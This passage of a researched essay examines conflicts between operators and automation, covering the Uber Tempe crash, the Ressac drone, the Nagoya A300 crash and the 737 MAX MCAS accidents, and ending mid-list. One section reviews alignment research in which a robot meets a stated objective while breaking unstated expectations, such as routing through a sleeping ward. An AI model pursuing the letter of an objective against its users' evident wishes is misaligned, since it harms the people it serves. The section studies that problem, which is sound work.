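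The purpose was to prevent phantom braking, since Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. As with the A320's test for being on the ground, the designers had to weigh two kinds of error against each other, and they relied on a person to handle the kind they had made more likely.

After that second, the software would brake to the permitted limit if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and begin to slow the car gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

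Besides the delay, Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum. That was more time than it had. A rough calculation from NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had braked at once, but within these limits, the impact speed would still have been above 30 mph. Without the limits, the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road and would have needed about 21 metres to stop. It had about 22, though real brakes take a moment to reach full force.

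The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had the car switch this off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active and 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked. However, in a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, the standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down substantially before hitting it.

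After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to treat crossing the road as a possible goal for any pedestrian. It removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable. It also found a way to keep Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian about 88 metres away and braked in time to avoid her. Uber reported that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence for the 45 mph it had allowed before.

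### What the safety driver could have seen

The safety driver was streaming a television programme on her phone. Video from inside the car shows that, while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

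The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The car had come out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, with a clear view of the road. Investigators who visited at night found that the streetlights lit her path well enough for a driver to see her, although the car's forward video looks very dark and shows her only about two seconds before the collision. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer driving the car could see a colleague with a bicycle when the car was 637 feet from the point of impact. That officer was driving at 5 mph in a planned test, so an ordinary driver would probably need to be closer.

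Uber's design relied on the safety driver to see a situation correctly and intervene when the software got it wrong. The safety driver wasn't looking, so her perception of the woman never conflicted with the software's output. The system didn't alert her when it began to suppress braking, so nothing prompted her to check the software when a check was most needed.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system. It describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that tends to develop when a system rarely fails. She had completed this test route 73 times with the system in control. This explanation has some merit, although watching a programme is a choice as well as a lapse of attention.

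Uber's practices made such a lapse more likely and harder to catch, and the NTSB counts them among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had cameras facing its safety drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. When supervisors did review them, between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones. The NTSB also counts the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

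### The Ressac helicopter

Sometimes both parties have accurate sensors and suitable categories, but one changes state and the other doesn't find out. Pizziol and colleagues describe a case that occurred by chance in July 2011, during a test of the planning software on Ressac, an experimental helicopter drone operated by the French aerospace research centre Onera.

In automatic flight, Ressac was to follow a three-phase plan, flying from its starting position to waypoint alpha, then to beta, and finally to gamma. When Ressac reached a waypoint, the software moved on to the next phase and sent the ground station an update that advanced the team's procedure to the same phase.

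One pilot worked at the ground station and another in the field. There was also a safety pilot, required by regulation, who could take over manually at any time using a switch that cut out the automation. The software received no information about the switch's position.

While Ressac was on its way to alpha, it began to rain. The safety pilot took over to land the helicopter and accidentally flew it over alpha. The software registered the waypoint as reached and went on to phase 2. It sent its update to the ground station, but the procedure there could advance only during automatic flight, so the update had no effect. Then the rain stopped, and the safety pilot returned control to the automation.

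| Event | Phase in the software | Phase in the team's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Ressac flies automatically towards alpha | 1 | 1 |
| The safety pilot takes over in the rain | 1 | 1, interrupted |
| Ressac passes over alpha under manual control | 2 | 1, because the update is lost |
| The safety pilot switches back to automatic flight | 2, flying to beta | 1, expecting alpha |

Ressac headed for beta. The team expected it to resume its flight to alpha, could not understand what it was doing, and began to panic. About a dozen people were present besides the pilots, and all of them took the helicopter's behaviour for a failure, although the software was following its plan exactly.

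Pizziol and colleagues call this kind of change, which one party undergoes and the other can't see, a hidden transition. The software's move to phase 2 was hidden from the team, and the manual takeover was arguably hidden from the software. The software could change phase only in automatic flight, but it had no input from the switch, so it still registered automatic flight while the safety pilot was at the controls. The ground station and the software were in effect applying the same rule with different information about who was flying.

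The designers took Ressac's being over waypoint alpha as a sign that it had completed the first phase, much as the A320 at Warsaw used weight on its wheels as a sign that it had landed. In automatic flight, reaching alpha did mean that the phase was complete, but under manual control the helicopter could pass over alpha on its way somewhere else.

The people involved had seen nearly everything they needed to explain what happened. They knew that the safety pilot had taken over, and they could watch the helicopter. But they did not connect an accidental pass over a waypoint with the phase stored in the software. More observers did not help, because they all shared the same expectation.

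Pizziol and colleagues suggest that designers could prevent this either by allowing the phase to change only when both parties take part, or by making sure that each party learns of the other's changes. They point out that the second solution is less certain when the party being informed is a person, who may miss or misunderstand the message.

### Mode changes that pilots don't command

The same thing happens in cockpits when an autopilot changes mode without a direct command. These indirect mode changes may result from the autopilot's own logic, the conditions it senses, or something the pilot did for another purpose. On an MD-88 airliner, for example, a pilot selected a new climb mode, which cancelled the autopilot's preparation to level off, and the aircraft climbed through its target altitude.

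An indirect mode change, which the pilot did not command, can change what the pilot's next input does. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew tried to set a descent path of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway. This was a mode error, in which an operator gives an input that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Mode errors can also happen without an indirect change, since pilots can forget a mode they selected themselves, but indirect changes give pilots another way to be wrong about the current mode.

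It can be hard to establish afterwards whether the crew or the automation changed the mode. On 12 February 2025, another Alliance Airlines Embraer 190 was approaching Darwin when its approach mode unexpectedly disarmed and the flight director went back to its basic modes. ATSB's *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin* (2025) leaves open whether the cause was a synchronisation problem in the system or something the pilot flying had done. A crew in the middle of an approach may also struggle to tell, given that investigators couldn't settle the question with the evidence in front of them.

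*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998) brings together a series of studies that Woods and Sarter carried out with airline pilots during the 1990s. They talked to pilots and instructors, surveyed pilots about their experience with cockpit automation, examined incidents from ordinary flights, and observed crews in flight simulators. In the simulators, crews faced specific situations that required them to coordinate with the automation, so the researchers could watch problems develop as well as hear about them afterwards.

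Pilots described their difficulties in questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" According to Woods and Sarter, an automation surprise begins well before anyone asks such a question. It starts when a wrong input or an indirect mode change leaves the automation set up to do something other than what the crew think. The crew usually discover this mismatch when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend, rather than from the displays that show the automation's state. By then there may be little time to recover.

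Woods and Sarter found that the risk of surprise is greatest when three conditions occur together:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from the crew.
- The crew have gaps in their understanding of how it works in different situations.
- The automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

The Ressac case meets all three. The software changed phase on its own, nobody on the team understood how it would respond to passing over the waypoint under manual control, and the one message that might have alerted them had no effect.

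Operators can misunderstand automation even when they have learned how it works. Olson describes inert knowledge, which people have learned but can't recall when they need it. This problem is common with automation, especially for actions that pilots rarely have to perform. It may explain why general aviation pilots in the simulator experiment described earlier could recite the autopilot's logic before the flight but didn't notice it operating during the flight.

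It is harder to say how often surprises occur. Olson reports that most pilots in earlier surveys had been surprised by automation, but a pilot could say this after a single surprise in a long career. Woods and Sarter found that breakdowns between crews and automation occurred occasionally in ordinary flights, mostly without significant consequences, and contributed to a small number of accidents and near misses. They credit the rarity of serious consequences largely to the pilots, who learn to work around the automation's weaknesses and sometimes avoid its more troublesome features. If they are right, a low accident rate does not show that pilots understand the automation well.

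### Surprise without mode confusion

Researchers disagree about how much of this difference in perception is caused by pilots losing track of modes. In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), Robert de Boer and Sidney Dekker used a field survey of airline pilots to compare two explanations of surprise. The first is that an individual pilot's attention or awareness fails. The second is that surprise is part of the ordinary work of making sense of a complicated system, in which the knowledge needed is spread across people, displays and software. The survey answers fitted the second explanation better.

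This partly agrees with Woods and Sarter, who also reject the idea that surprises are simply human error and describe them as breakdowns in coordination between crews and automation. It is a stronger challenge to the narrower view that a pilot who always knew the current mode would seldom be surprised.

The events near Cairns support de Boer and Dekker on this point. The crew had selected the lateral navigation mode before take-off, and the autopilot turned right while it was in that mode. Nothing in ATSB's account suggests that they were mistaken about the mode, but they did not know where the computer had put the track. Similarly, the Ressac team knew that the helicopter was flying automatically but was mistaken about the phase of the mission. A display that showed only the current mode would not have prevented either surprise.

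In a survey, however, pilots can report only the surprises they noticed. Most of the pilots in the simulator experiment never noticed the conflict, so a survey would have missed them. Such cases are the most likely to support the explanation that de Boer and Dekker's data did not support.

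## How can automation built to serve an operator pursue a different goal?

An automated system can pursue a different goal from its operator's even when its sensors and software work correctly. Its designers may have built in a goal that no longer suits the situation, or the operator may have set a goal by accident. An operator can also choose a goal deliberately and still get the wrong result, because the actual situation differs from the one the operator had in mind.

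### The state a controller restores

A controller's goal is the state it acts to restore. An autopilot holding 5,000 feet lowers the nose if a gust lifts the aircraft and raises it if the aircraft sinks. The state can also be a speed or a flight path.

A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom when someone nudges it, but it has no goal in this sense because it has no stored target that someone could change. The autopilot has one, and if the pilot changes it to 7,000 feet, the autopilot will take the aircraft there.

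On this definition, an autopilot's goal depends on its mode and on the values the pilot has entered, so the goal can change in an instant. A pilot who pushes on the controls moves the aircraft away from the target, just as a gust does, and the autopilot will counteract both unless its designers have given it some way to distinguish them.

### A goal that the situation has overtaken

Designers often have to decide in advance what automation should aim for at a particular point in a task. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes a case from September 1993, when an Air France Boeing 747 was approaching Tahiti on a clear night. At the missed approach point, where a pilot who can't see the runway must give up the landing, the automatic flight system began a go-around, a maneuver in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away under high thrust.

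The pilot wanted to land, so he held the thrust levers back by hand and continued. This opposed the automation's output but did not change its goal. During the landing one lever slipped from his hand, and that engine went to full forward thrust while others were in reverse. The aircraft veered off the runway and ended up in a lagoon. Everyone got out, with four minor injuries.

A go-around at that point is a sensible default for a pilot in cloud, but it was wrong that night because the reason for it did not apply. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, similarly finds that the values people want an AI system to support depend heavily on the context in which it operates and are hard to express. The review therefore treats alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. Designers of a rule-bound system can continue that process only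 by changing the rules.

### China Airlines 140 at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R from Taipei crashed while approaching Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The crew had accidentally selected go-around mode while trying to land, and for about half a minute they and the autopilots worked against each other. The official account is the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

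Two surfaces at the tail of an A300 raise or lower its nose. The larger one, the horizontal stabiliser, moves slowly to keep the aircraft in balance, or "in trim". The elevators, hinged panels along its rear edge, respond to the pilot's control wheel. The whole assembly has about three times the area of the elevators alone, so moving the stabiliser one degree has much more effect than moving the elevators one degree.

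Pilots select go-around mode with the go lever, a small lever below the knob of the thrust lever. It moves in the same direction as the thrust lever does when a pilot reduces thrust, which makes it possible to trigger by mistake. The first officer, who was flying by hand, did so at about 1,070 feet. The flight recorder shows what followed:

| Seconds after go lever | Event | Stabiliser (degrees nose-up) | Elevators (degrees nose-down) | Aircraft's pitch (degrees nose-up) |
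|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First officer triggers the go lever | 5.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| 13 | Both autopilots come on, in go-around mode | 5.3 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 26 | First officer is still pushing, and the aircraft is descending | 9.5 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 32 | Stabiliser reaches its full nose-up position | 12.3 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 44 | First officer disconnects the autopilots | 12.3 | 9.9 | 5.5 |
| 52 | Stall protection increases thrust | 12.3 | 9.9 | 8.6 |
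| 58 | Captain takes over | 12.3 | 14.1 | 10.6 |
| 66 | Captain calls "go lever" and adds thrust | 12.3 | 14.1 | 21.5 |
| 80 | Stall warning sounds | 8.1 | 11.7 | 52.2 |
| 100 | Aircraft hits the ground | | | |

The extra thrust made the aircraft level off above its proper descent path. The captain noticed the cause within seconds and told the first officer to disengage it. Then someone switched on both autopilots. The FAA names the first officer, but the Commission could not determine who did it. The crew may have hoped the autopilots would return the aircraft to the descent path, but go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots came on in that mode.

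On the captain's instructions, the first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward, which held the elevators nose-down. The autopilots could not move the elevators against him, but they could still move the stabiliser, and drove it nose-up. For a while the two effects roughly cancelled out. Three sounds on the recordings were probably the first officer using the trim switch on his control wheel to relieve the force, but the switch does not work when an autopilot is engaged.

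The captain told the first officer twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode, so he knew which mode it was in. A display of the current mode therefore did not resolve the conflict. The crew seem not to have known how to leave the mode. Pressing the button for landing mode did not cancel go-around mode. They first had to select a different vertical mode and a different lateral one, and the Commission infers that they tried only the landing button. They had set the automation's goal with one small movement, but removing it took a procedure that pilots rarely needed at that stage of a flight.

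Disconnecting the autopilots stopped them from commanding a climb but left the stabiliser where it was. Two seconds later the first officer told the captain he still could not push the nose down. The captain took over, pushed the wheel fully forward and briefly reduced thrust, apparently still hoping to land. He then decided to go around. The A300's engines hang below the wings, so more thrust also raises the nose. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, the speed fell below 90 knots, and the aircraft stalled and dived into the ground beside the runway.

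By the time the captain added thrust, the autopilots were off and he had decided to go around, which was what they had been set to do. The conflict in goals was over, but it had left the stabiliser in a position that made an ordinary go-around uncontrollable unless someone moved it back.

The stall protection is another example of an automatic response that no longer suited the situation. It was designed to prevent a stall, which was also the crew's goal. It called for maximum thrust whenever the angle between the wing and the oncoming air passed a limit, which was 11.5 degrees in this configuration. With the stabiliser fully nose-up, the extra thrust raised the nose further and brought the aircraft closer to a stall. The Commission lists this among the causes. The crew and the system differed in their intermediate goals, since the captain's first response was to pull the thrust levers back.

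### Why both could continue

In most modes, an A300 autopilot of this type disconnected if a pilot pushed or pulled the control wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force, but it stayed engaged in go-around mode and in the last part of an automatic landing. In those cases, a pilot's push overrode the autopilot's control of the elevators but not of the stabiliser. The Commission concluded that this design allowed "two control inputs for two different objectives" at once, and that nothing warned the pilots when this happened.

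Airbus had originally designed the aircraft to give such a warning, a sound that played whenever the stabiliser moved. According to British investigators, their country's regulator found the sound excessive in automatic landings and asked Airbus to reduce it. Airbus removed it altogether for flight with the autopilot in command.

The override was meant to let pilots overpower a malfunctioning autopilot. According to the FAA, the designers assumed that crews would not keep pushing for long while the autopilot was on. The operating manual warned pilots that the autopilot would move the stabiliser against them. But it presented the override as a protection against abnormal behaviour and told pilots not to use it when the autopilot was working normally, without saying how to tell the difference. A pilot whose aircraft won't descend has some reason to think the autopilot has failed.

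Three earlier incidents had shown that the assumption was unsafe:

- **March 1985.** The crew of an A300 pushed the nose down to continue a descent after the autopilot had begun to hold the altitude they had selected.
- **Helsinki, January 1989.** The captain of an A300 triggered the go levers by mistake and pushed forward to stop the aircraft from climbing.
- **Moscow, February 1991.** Air traffic control told the crew of an A310 to go around, and the pilot pushed forward because the autopilot was raising the nose too far. The aircraft later pitched up to about 88 degrees and slowed to 30 knots, and it went through four cycles of steep climbs and dives before the crew recovered.

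In each case the stabiliser moved nose-up against the pilot, but the mismatch in goals was different. In 1985 the autopilot was holding an altitude that the crew had chosen but no longer wanted. In Moscow the pilot and the autopilot were both flying a go-around, and their goals differed only in how steeply to climb.

On 24 June 1993, Airbus issued a service bulletin that extended the 15-kilogram disconnect to go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus recommended the change but did not make it mandatory. China Airlines judged it not urgent and planned to modify its flight control computers when they next needed repair. None went for repair before the accident. The Commission believes the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and prevented the dangerous stabiliser position. It criticised Airbus for acting slowly and for not explaining the incidents well enough for airlines to see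 how serious they were.

The French authorities made the change compulsory in August 1994, and the FAA later gave US operators 60 days to carry it out. The 400-foot limit meant that a pilot who pushed against a go-around below that height could still end up with the stabiliser fully nose-up. The NTSB (1994) went further and recommended a disconnect that worked at any altitude and in any mode, and an alert whenever the stabiliser moved.

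The disconnect gives the autopilot a crude way to distinguish a pilot's input from a gust. A force of 15 kilograms on the control wheel is another proxy, for the pilot's disagreement. It seems a good one, since few pilots push that hard when they are content with what the aircraft is doing.

### A goal for the world the operator imagined

Operators can also choose an objective deliberately, enter it correctly and still dislike the result when the machine achieves it. Researchers in value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system's objectives to match what its user wants, often attribute this to the difficulty of expressing wishes as numerical scores. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) identifies a different cause. People choose an objective by predicting what the machine will do with it, and their prediction depends on what they believe about the machine and its surroundings.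 If those beliefs are wrong, even a well-expressed objective can produce a result they don't want.

They show this in a setting without numerical scores. A situation is a set of facts that are true or false, an action makes some facts true and others false, and a plan is a sequence of actions. The user has a full goal, G*, but states only part of it, Gᴴ. The stated goal is misaligned if the robot has some plan that makes everything in Gᴴ true but leaves something in G* false.

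In one example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's shortest plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. This meets the stated goal, but the user wanted tea from good leaves and had either forgotten to say so or not realised that the poor ones were an option.

The same objective can produce different plans. Suppose a nurse sends a robot across a hospital at night and gives it a score of 100 minus the number of seconds it takes. The robot can take a corridor or a shortcut through a ward. The nurse remembers that the ward has heavy doors, which would slow the robot down, but the hospital has since fitted motors to the doors, and the robot can open them.

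| Route | Time in nurse's model | Score in nurse's model | Time in robot's model | Score in robot's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 60 seconds | 40 | 60 seconds | 40 |
| Ward | 90 seconds | 10 | 40 seconds | 60 |

The nurse doesn't want the robot to wake the patients, but sees no need to say so because the fastest route in the nurse's model avoids the ward. The robot goes through the ward. It has followed the objective exactly, and a more powerful optimiser would do the same. A weaker optimiser that stopped at the first route it found might have taken the corridor and satisfied the nurse.

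A penalty of more than 20 points for entering the ward would solve the problem. But in the nurse's model, the robot takes the corridor even without a penalty, so the nurse can't work out how large the penalty should be. If the nurse sets a 10-point penalty as a precaution, the ward still scores 50 against the corridor's 40.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give a general account of such cases. They represent what a person expects as a set of limits on how often the robot visits certain states, counting later visits for less. The nurse's expectations are that the robot visits the ward with a frequency of exactly zero and its destination with a frequency above zero. Two definitions follow, in which a policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in every state:

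- A reward function is **human-sufficient** if every policy that the person thinks the robot might choose would meet all the expectations in the person's model.
- A human-sufficient reward function is **misspecified** if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's model breaks an expectation there.

The nurse's score is both. The nurse sees nothing wrong with it, so checking it more carefully against the same beliefs would not help.

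In the hospital, a large enough penalty would work in both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no reward function works in both. In their example, a robot has two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and its supervisor mistakes each for the other. Any reward that produces the safe state in the supervisor's model has to favour the switch that is actually unsafe. The supervisor would see a reward that led the real robot to safety as a mistake.

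The example depends on the formalism, in which the robot earns reward for taking an action in a state. Once it has pressed a switch it can take no further action, so the supervisor can reward only the pressing of a switch. If the supervisor could reward the safe state itself, the robot would press the other switch to reach it. This is a good argument for specifying outcomes instead of actions where possible. It isn't a complete solution, because the nurse specified an outcome, a fast delivery, but left out another that seemed certain.

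Both papers propose that the robot instead try to work out what the person expected. In the tea example, the user suggests a plan in which the robot fetches a ladder, climbs it and takes the good leaves from the top of the cupboard. This robot can't climb ladders, but it can simulate the plan in the user's model. In the simulated result, there is tea, the leaves are good and the ladder stands by the cupboard. Everything the user wants should be somewhere in that result, and the robot can ask which parts matter. Asking the user whether tea is all they want would work less well, because people don't list things they can't imagine going differently, such as tea having water in it.

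To do this, the robot needs a fairly accurate estimate of what the user believes about it, which may be hard to get. It could also explain its own model until the user's model matches, an approach called model reconciliation, or remain unsure of the goal and let the user stop it, as in a problem called the off-switch game. The account also treats the robot's model as true, but at Warsaw and in Tempe the automation's model was wrong. A full comparison therefore needs the actual world as well as both models. If the hospital had locked the ward doors that evening without updating the robot's map, the robot's best plan would have failed by its own score as well as the nurse's.

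The captain at Nagoya may also have expected the autopilot to behave like a Boeing 747's. He had previously flown 747s, and the Commission considers it possible that this led him to believe a pilot could safely override the autopilot by hand.

### Do only the designers have goals?

A natural objection is that machines like these have no goals, and that saying an autopilot is trying to climb is only a loose way of saying what its designers wanted. The objection is right about responsibility. Airbus chose what the autopilot would do in go-around mode, so nobody could sensibly blame the autopilot for it.

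This account doesn't describe the conflict at Nagoya very well, though. During the half-minute the autopilots were on, the crew wanted to land. The designers wanted the aircraft to climb when its pilots had decided to go around, and these pilots had not. Nobody seems to have wanted the aircraft to climb at that moment, yet the automation kept moving the stabiliser to make it climb. A conditional goal, to climb whenever go-around mode was active, accurately describes what the designers built, but they would hardly have endorsed it for this case. The state a controller restores can differ from what anyone wants, so a word for that state is useful.

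The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends this way of speaking on practical grounds. In what he calls the intentional stance, people treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals because this lets them predict its behaviour. If the A300's pilot thinks of the autopilot as having a goal, he can predict that it will compensate for as long as he pushes, until it runs out of travel. He can also predict that pushing harder won't help, but that changing the target or disconnecting the autopilot will stop the opposition. The same predictions apply to the altitude hold of 1985 and the go-arounds at Helsinki and Moscow. A complete description of the computers, motors and control surfaces would imply all of this, but a pilot would struggle to work it out during an approach.

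The word "goal" can also mislead, because an autopilot in go-around mode has a target but no information about the reason for it. A person who wanted to go around would know that the purpose was to stay safe, and would stop raising the nose if the aircraft was about to stall. The autopilot also doesn't look for other ways to reach its target, as a determined person might. At Nagoya, for example, the stabiliser reached its full nose-up position and stayed there.

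Describing the autopilot as an opponent is most dangerous after it has disconnected, because the stabiliser stays where the autopilot left it and the aircraft can keep resisting the pilot. In Moscow, the crew did not recognise that the stabiliser was out of position. They continued to believe that the autopilot was engaged, which is a reasonable inference if one thinks that only an opponent could be pushing back. At Helsinki, the captain regained control by turning the manual trim wheel, which moves the stabiliser directly.

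## What happens when both act on the same controls?

When an operator and an automated system give opposing commands to the same controls, each tends to counter the other's input as if it were an outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind. If one pushes harder, the other may do the same, and this can continue until one side runs out of strength, control range, altitude or time.

### Two torques on one steering wheel

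Shared steering is a simple case. Some cars keep to their lane by turning the steering wheel with a motor while the driver's hands are still on it, so the wheel responds to the sum of two torques, or turning forces. Suppose the motor's torque is proportional to the gap between its target angle, θₘ, and the wheel's actual angle, θ. The driver's arms behave in much the same way around the angle the driver wants, θ_d:

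- Motor: Tₘ = K(θₘ − θ)
- Driver: T_d = D(θ_d − θ)

The motor's target is 0°, straight ahead, and the driver wants 4° to the left to pass a cyclist. Let K be 0.5 and D be 1.5 newton-metres per degree, and ignore the tyres' own pull towards the centre. The wheel then settles at 3° to the left, where each side applies 1.5 newton-metres against the other. In this stable conflict, the driver gets most of the turn but has to keep pushing to hold it.

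The balance between driver and motor stops being stable if the motor's torque keeps building for as long as an error remains. Designers often include this buildup because without it a steady crosswind would leave the car slightly off its line. Suppose the motor adds 0.1 newton-metres per second for each degree of error, and the driver holds the steering 4° from the motor's target. The motor's torque starts at 2 newton-metres and reaches 6 after ten seconds. The driver may notice only that the steering is getting heavier, and push harder.

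Engineers can measure this kind of conflict quite directly by recording the driver's torque and the motor's. When the two have opposite signs, the smaller one is effort that the other cancels out, and engineers can add up its size and duration. This measure can mislead, because a driver may oppose the motor only to soften an abrupt correction, without disagreeing about where to go. It also misses cases where the driver gives in and follows the wrong path, since there is then no opposing torque.

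A weaker motor reduces the conflict. Halving K in the example lets the wheel settle at about 3.4° and cuts the opposing torque to about 0.9 newton-metres. A designer could also have the motor ignore small deviations, or aim for the line this driver usually takes instead of the centre of the lane. But all three changes may also weaken the help a driver gets after drifting out of the lane by mistake.

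### How MCAS worked

Trim on an aircraft builds up too, as it did at Nagoya, where the pilot used the elevators to oppose the autopilot. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots and the automation both moved the stabiliser itself.

The automation was MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, a function in the flight control computers. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, rose above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down. The nose of the MAX tended to rise too easily at high angles of attack, and MCAS was meant to make the pilot pull harder to raise it further. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) overstates this purpose by describing MCAS as a response to an imminent stall.

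The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only the one that fed the computer in charge on that flight.

Pulling back on a 737's control column normally interrupts any nose-down trim, so that the pilot's intention prevails, but it did not stop MCAS. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling, since that is how an aircraft usually reaches a high angle of attack. Boeing therefore disabled the interruption while MCAS was active.

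The pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but using the switches also reset it. If the angle-of-attack reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS issued a new nose-down command. The designers had assumed that pilots would use the switches to bring the aircraft fully back into trim, so repeated commands would not add up.

To stop MCAS for good, pilots had to use the cut-out switches beside the thrust levers, which removed power from the trim motor. That also disabled their own electric trim, so they had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

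### Lion Air 610

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor, fitted the day before, read 21° too high.

The false reading affected the pilots' warnings as well as MCAS. As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, the standard warning of an approaching stall, and it shook for most of the flight. Messages appeared because the left and right instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. Just over two minutes into the flight, an automatic voice warned of low airspeed while the pilots' displays showed 306 and 318 knots. Seconds later, the markings for too slow and too fast met on the captain's display, so it showed no safe speed.

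When the flaps came fully up, automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about ten seconds. (Lower numbers mean more nose-down, and 4 is neutral.) The aircraft lost about 600 feet. The crew lowered the flaps again for a while, then raised them without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed.

For the next five minutes, MCAS and the captain moved the stabiliser back and forth. In one exchange, MCAS moved it from 6.2 to 4.7 units in six seconds. The captain held his trim switches for a total of eight seconds and brought it back to 6.3, but MCAS started again five seconds after he let go. With the flaps up, MCAS trimmed faster than the pilots' switches did, so reversing an MCAS command took longer than the command itself. The captain still kept the stabiliser within a workable range through 21 MCAS activations.

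Pizziol and colleagues list this sort of interaction among the known patterns of poor design. They class it as a limit on the operator's authority, in which the automation cancels what the pilot has just done. In their model, the pilot is unaware that this has happened. On flight 610, the captain could at least feel the aircraft going out of trim, but nothing in the cockpit identified the cause.

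The first officer was busy with other things. He searched for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, said that there wasn't one, then found it and began to read it aloud. He also had to answer air traffic control, which kept giving the crew new headings. Then the captain asked him to take the controls. The flight data recorder shows what happened next:

| Seconds before recording ended | Event | Stabiliser afterwards (units) | First officer's pull on the column |
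|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | Captain asks first officer to take over | | |
| 65 | First officer trims nose-up for 3 seconds | 5.4 | |
| 54 | Automatic nose-down trim for 8 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 46 | First officer trims for 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 39 | MCAS for about 3 seconds, then first officer trims for 1 second | 2.9 | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 35 | First officer trims for 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 27 | MCAS for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb (37 kg) |
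| 18 | First officer trims for 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 11 | MCAS for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb (42 kg) |
| 8 | First officer trims for 2 seconds, with the aircraft descending at over 10,000 feet per minute | | |
| 1 | MCAS starts again | | |

MCAS behaved much as it had before the handover, but the first officer responded differently. He pulled hard on the column and used the trim switches only briefly, for about 10 seconds in total against 23 seconds of nose-down trim. Pulling is the natural response to a falling nose, and on this aircraft it would normally also have interrupted the nose-down trim. The captain had kept the aircraft flying by pressing the switches for longer. The captain may not have been able to say why this worked, and investigators logged only a request and an acknowledgement at the handover.

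### The flight that landed

The same aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the day before with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS had pushed its nose down too. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure compare the two flights in the committee's 2020 report on the MAX. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cut-out switches. They did so and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

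The third pilot may have seen the pattern because he did not have to fly the aircraft, read the checklist or answer controllers, although he may also have known more. The cut-out ended the conflict over the controls because MCAS could no longer move the stabilizer. The underlying disagreement remained, as the sensor was still wrong and the captain's column still shook.

After landing, the captain logged several of the warnings but not the shaking column or the use of the cut-out switches. The crew could not report that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, because the alert for that was not available on this aircraft. The committee considers that recording the cut-out could have helped the next crew identify the problem. That seems right, but the captain would have had difficulty explaining the problem in a log entry, because the Lion Air pilots' manuals and training had not mentioned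 MCAS.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Less than five months later, on 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. Its reading jumped to 74.5° in less than a second, while the right sensor's reading never went much above 15°. The NTSB found that the left sensor had lost its vane when a foreign object, most likely a bird, hit it. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

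MCAS issued four commands in this flight:

- The first lasted nine seconds and left the stabiliser at 2.1 units, compared with 5.6 at take-off. The captain pulled with more than 90 lb (41 kg) of force and trimmed nose-up.
- The second came five seconds after he stopped trimming. The crew trimmed nose-up again.
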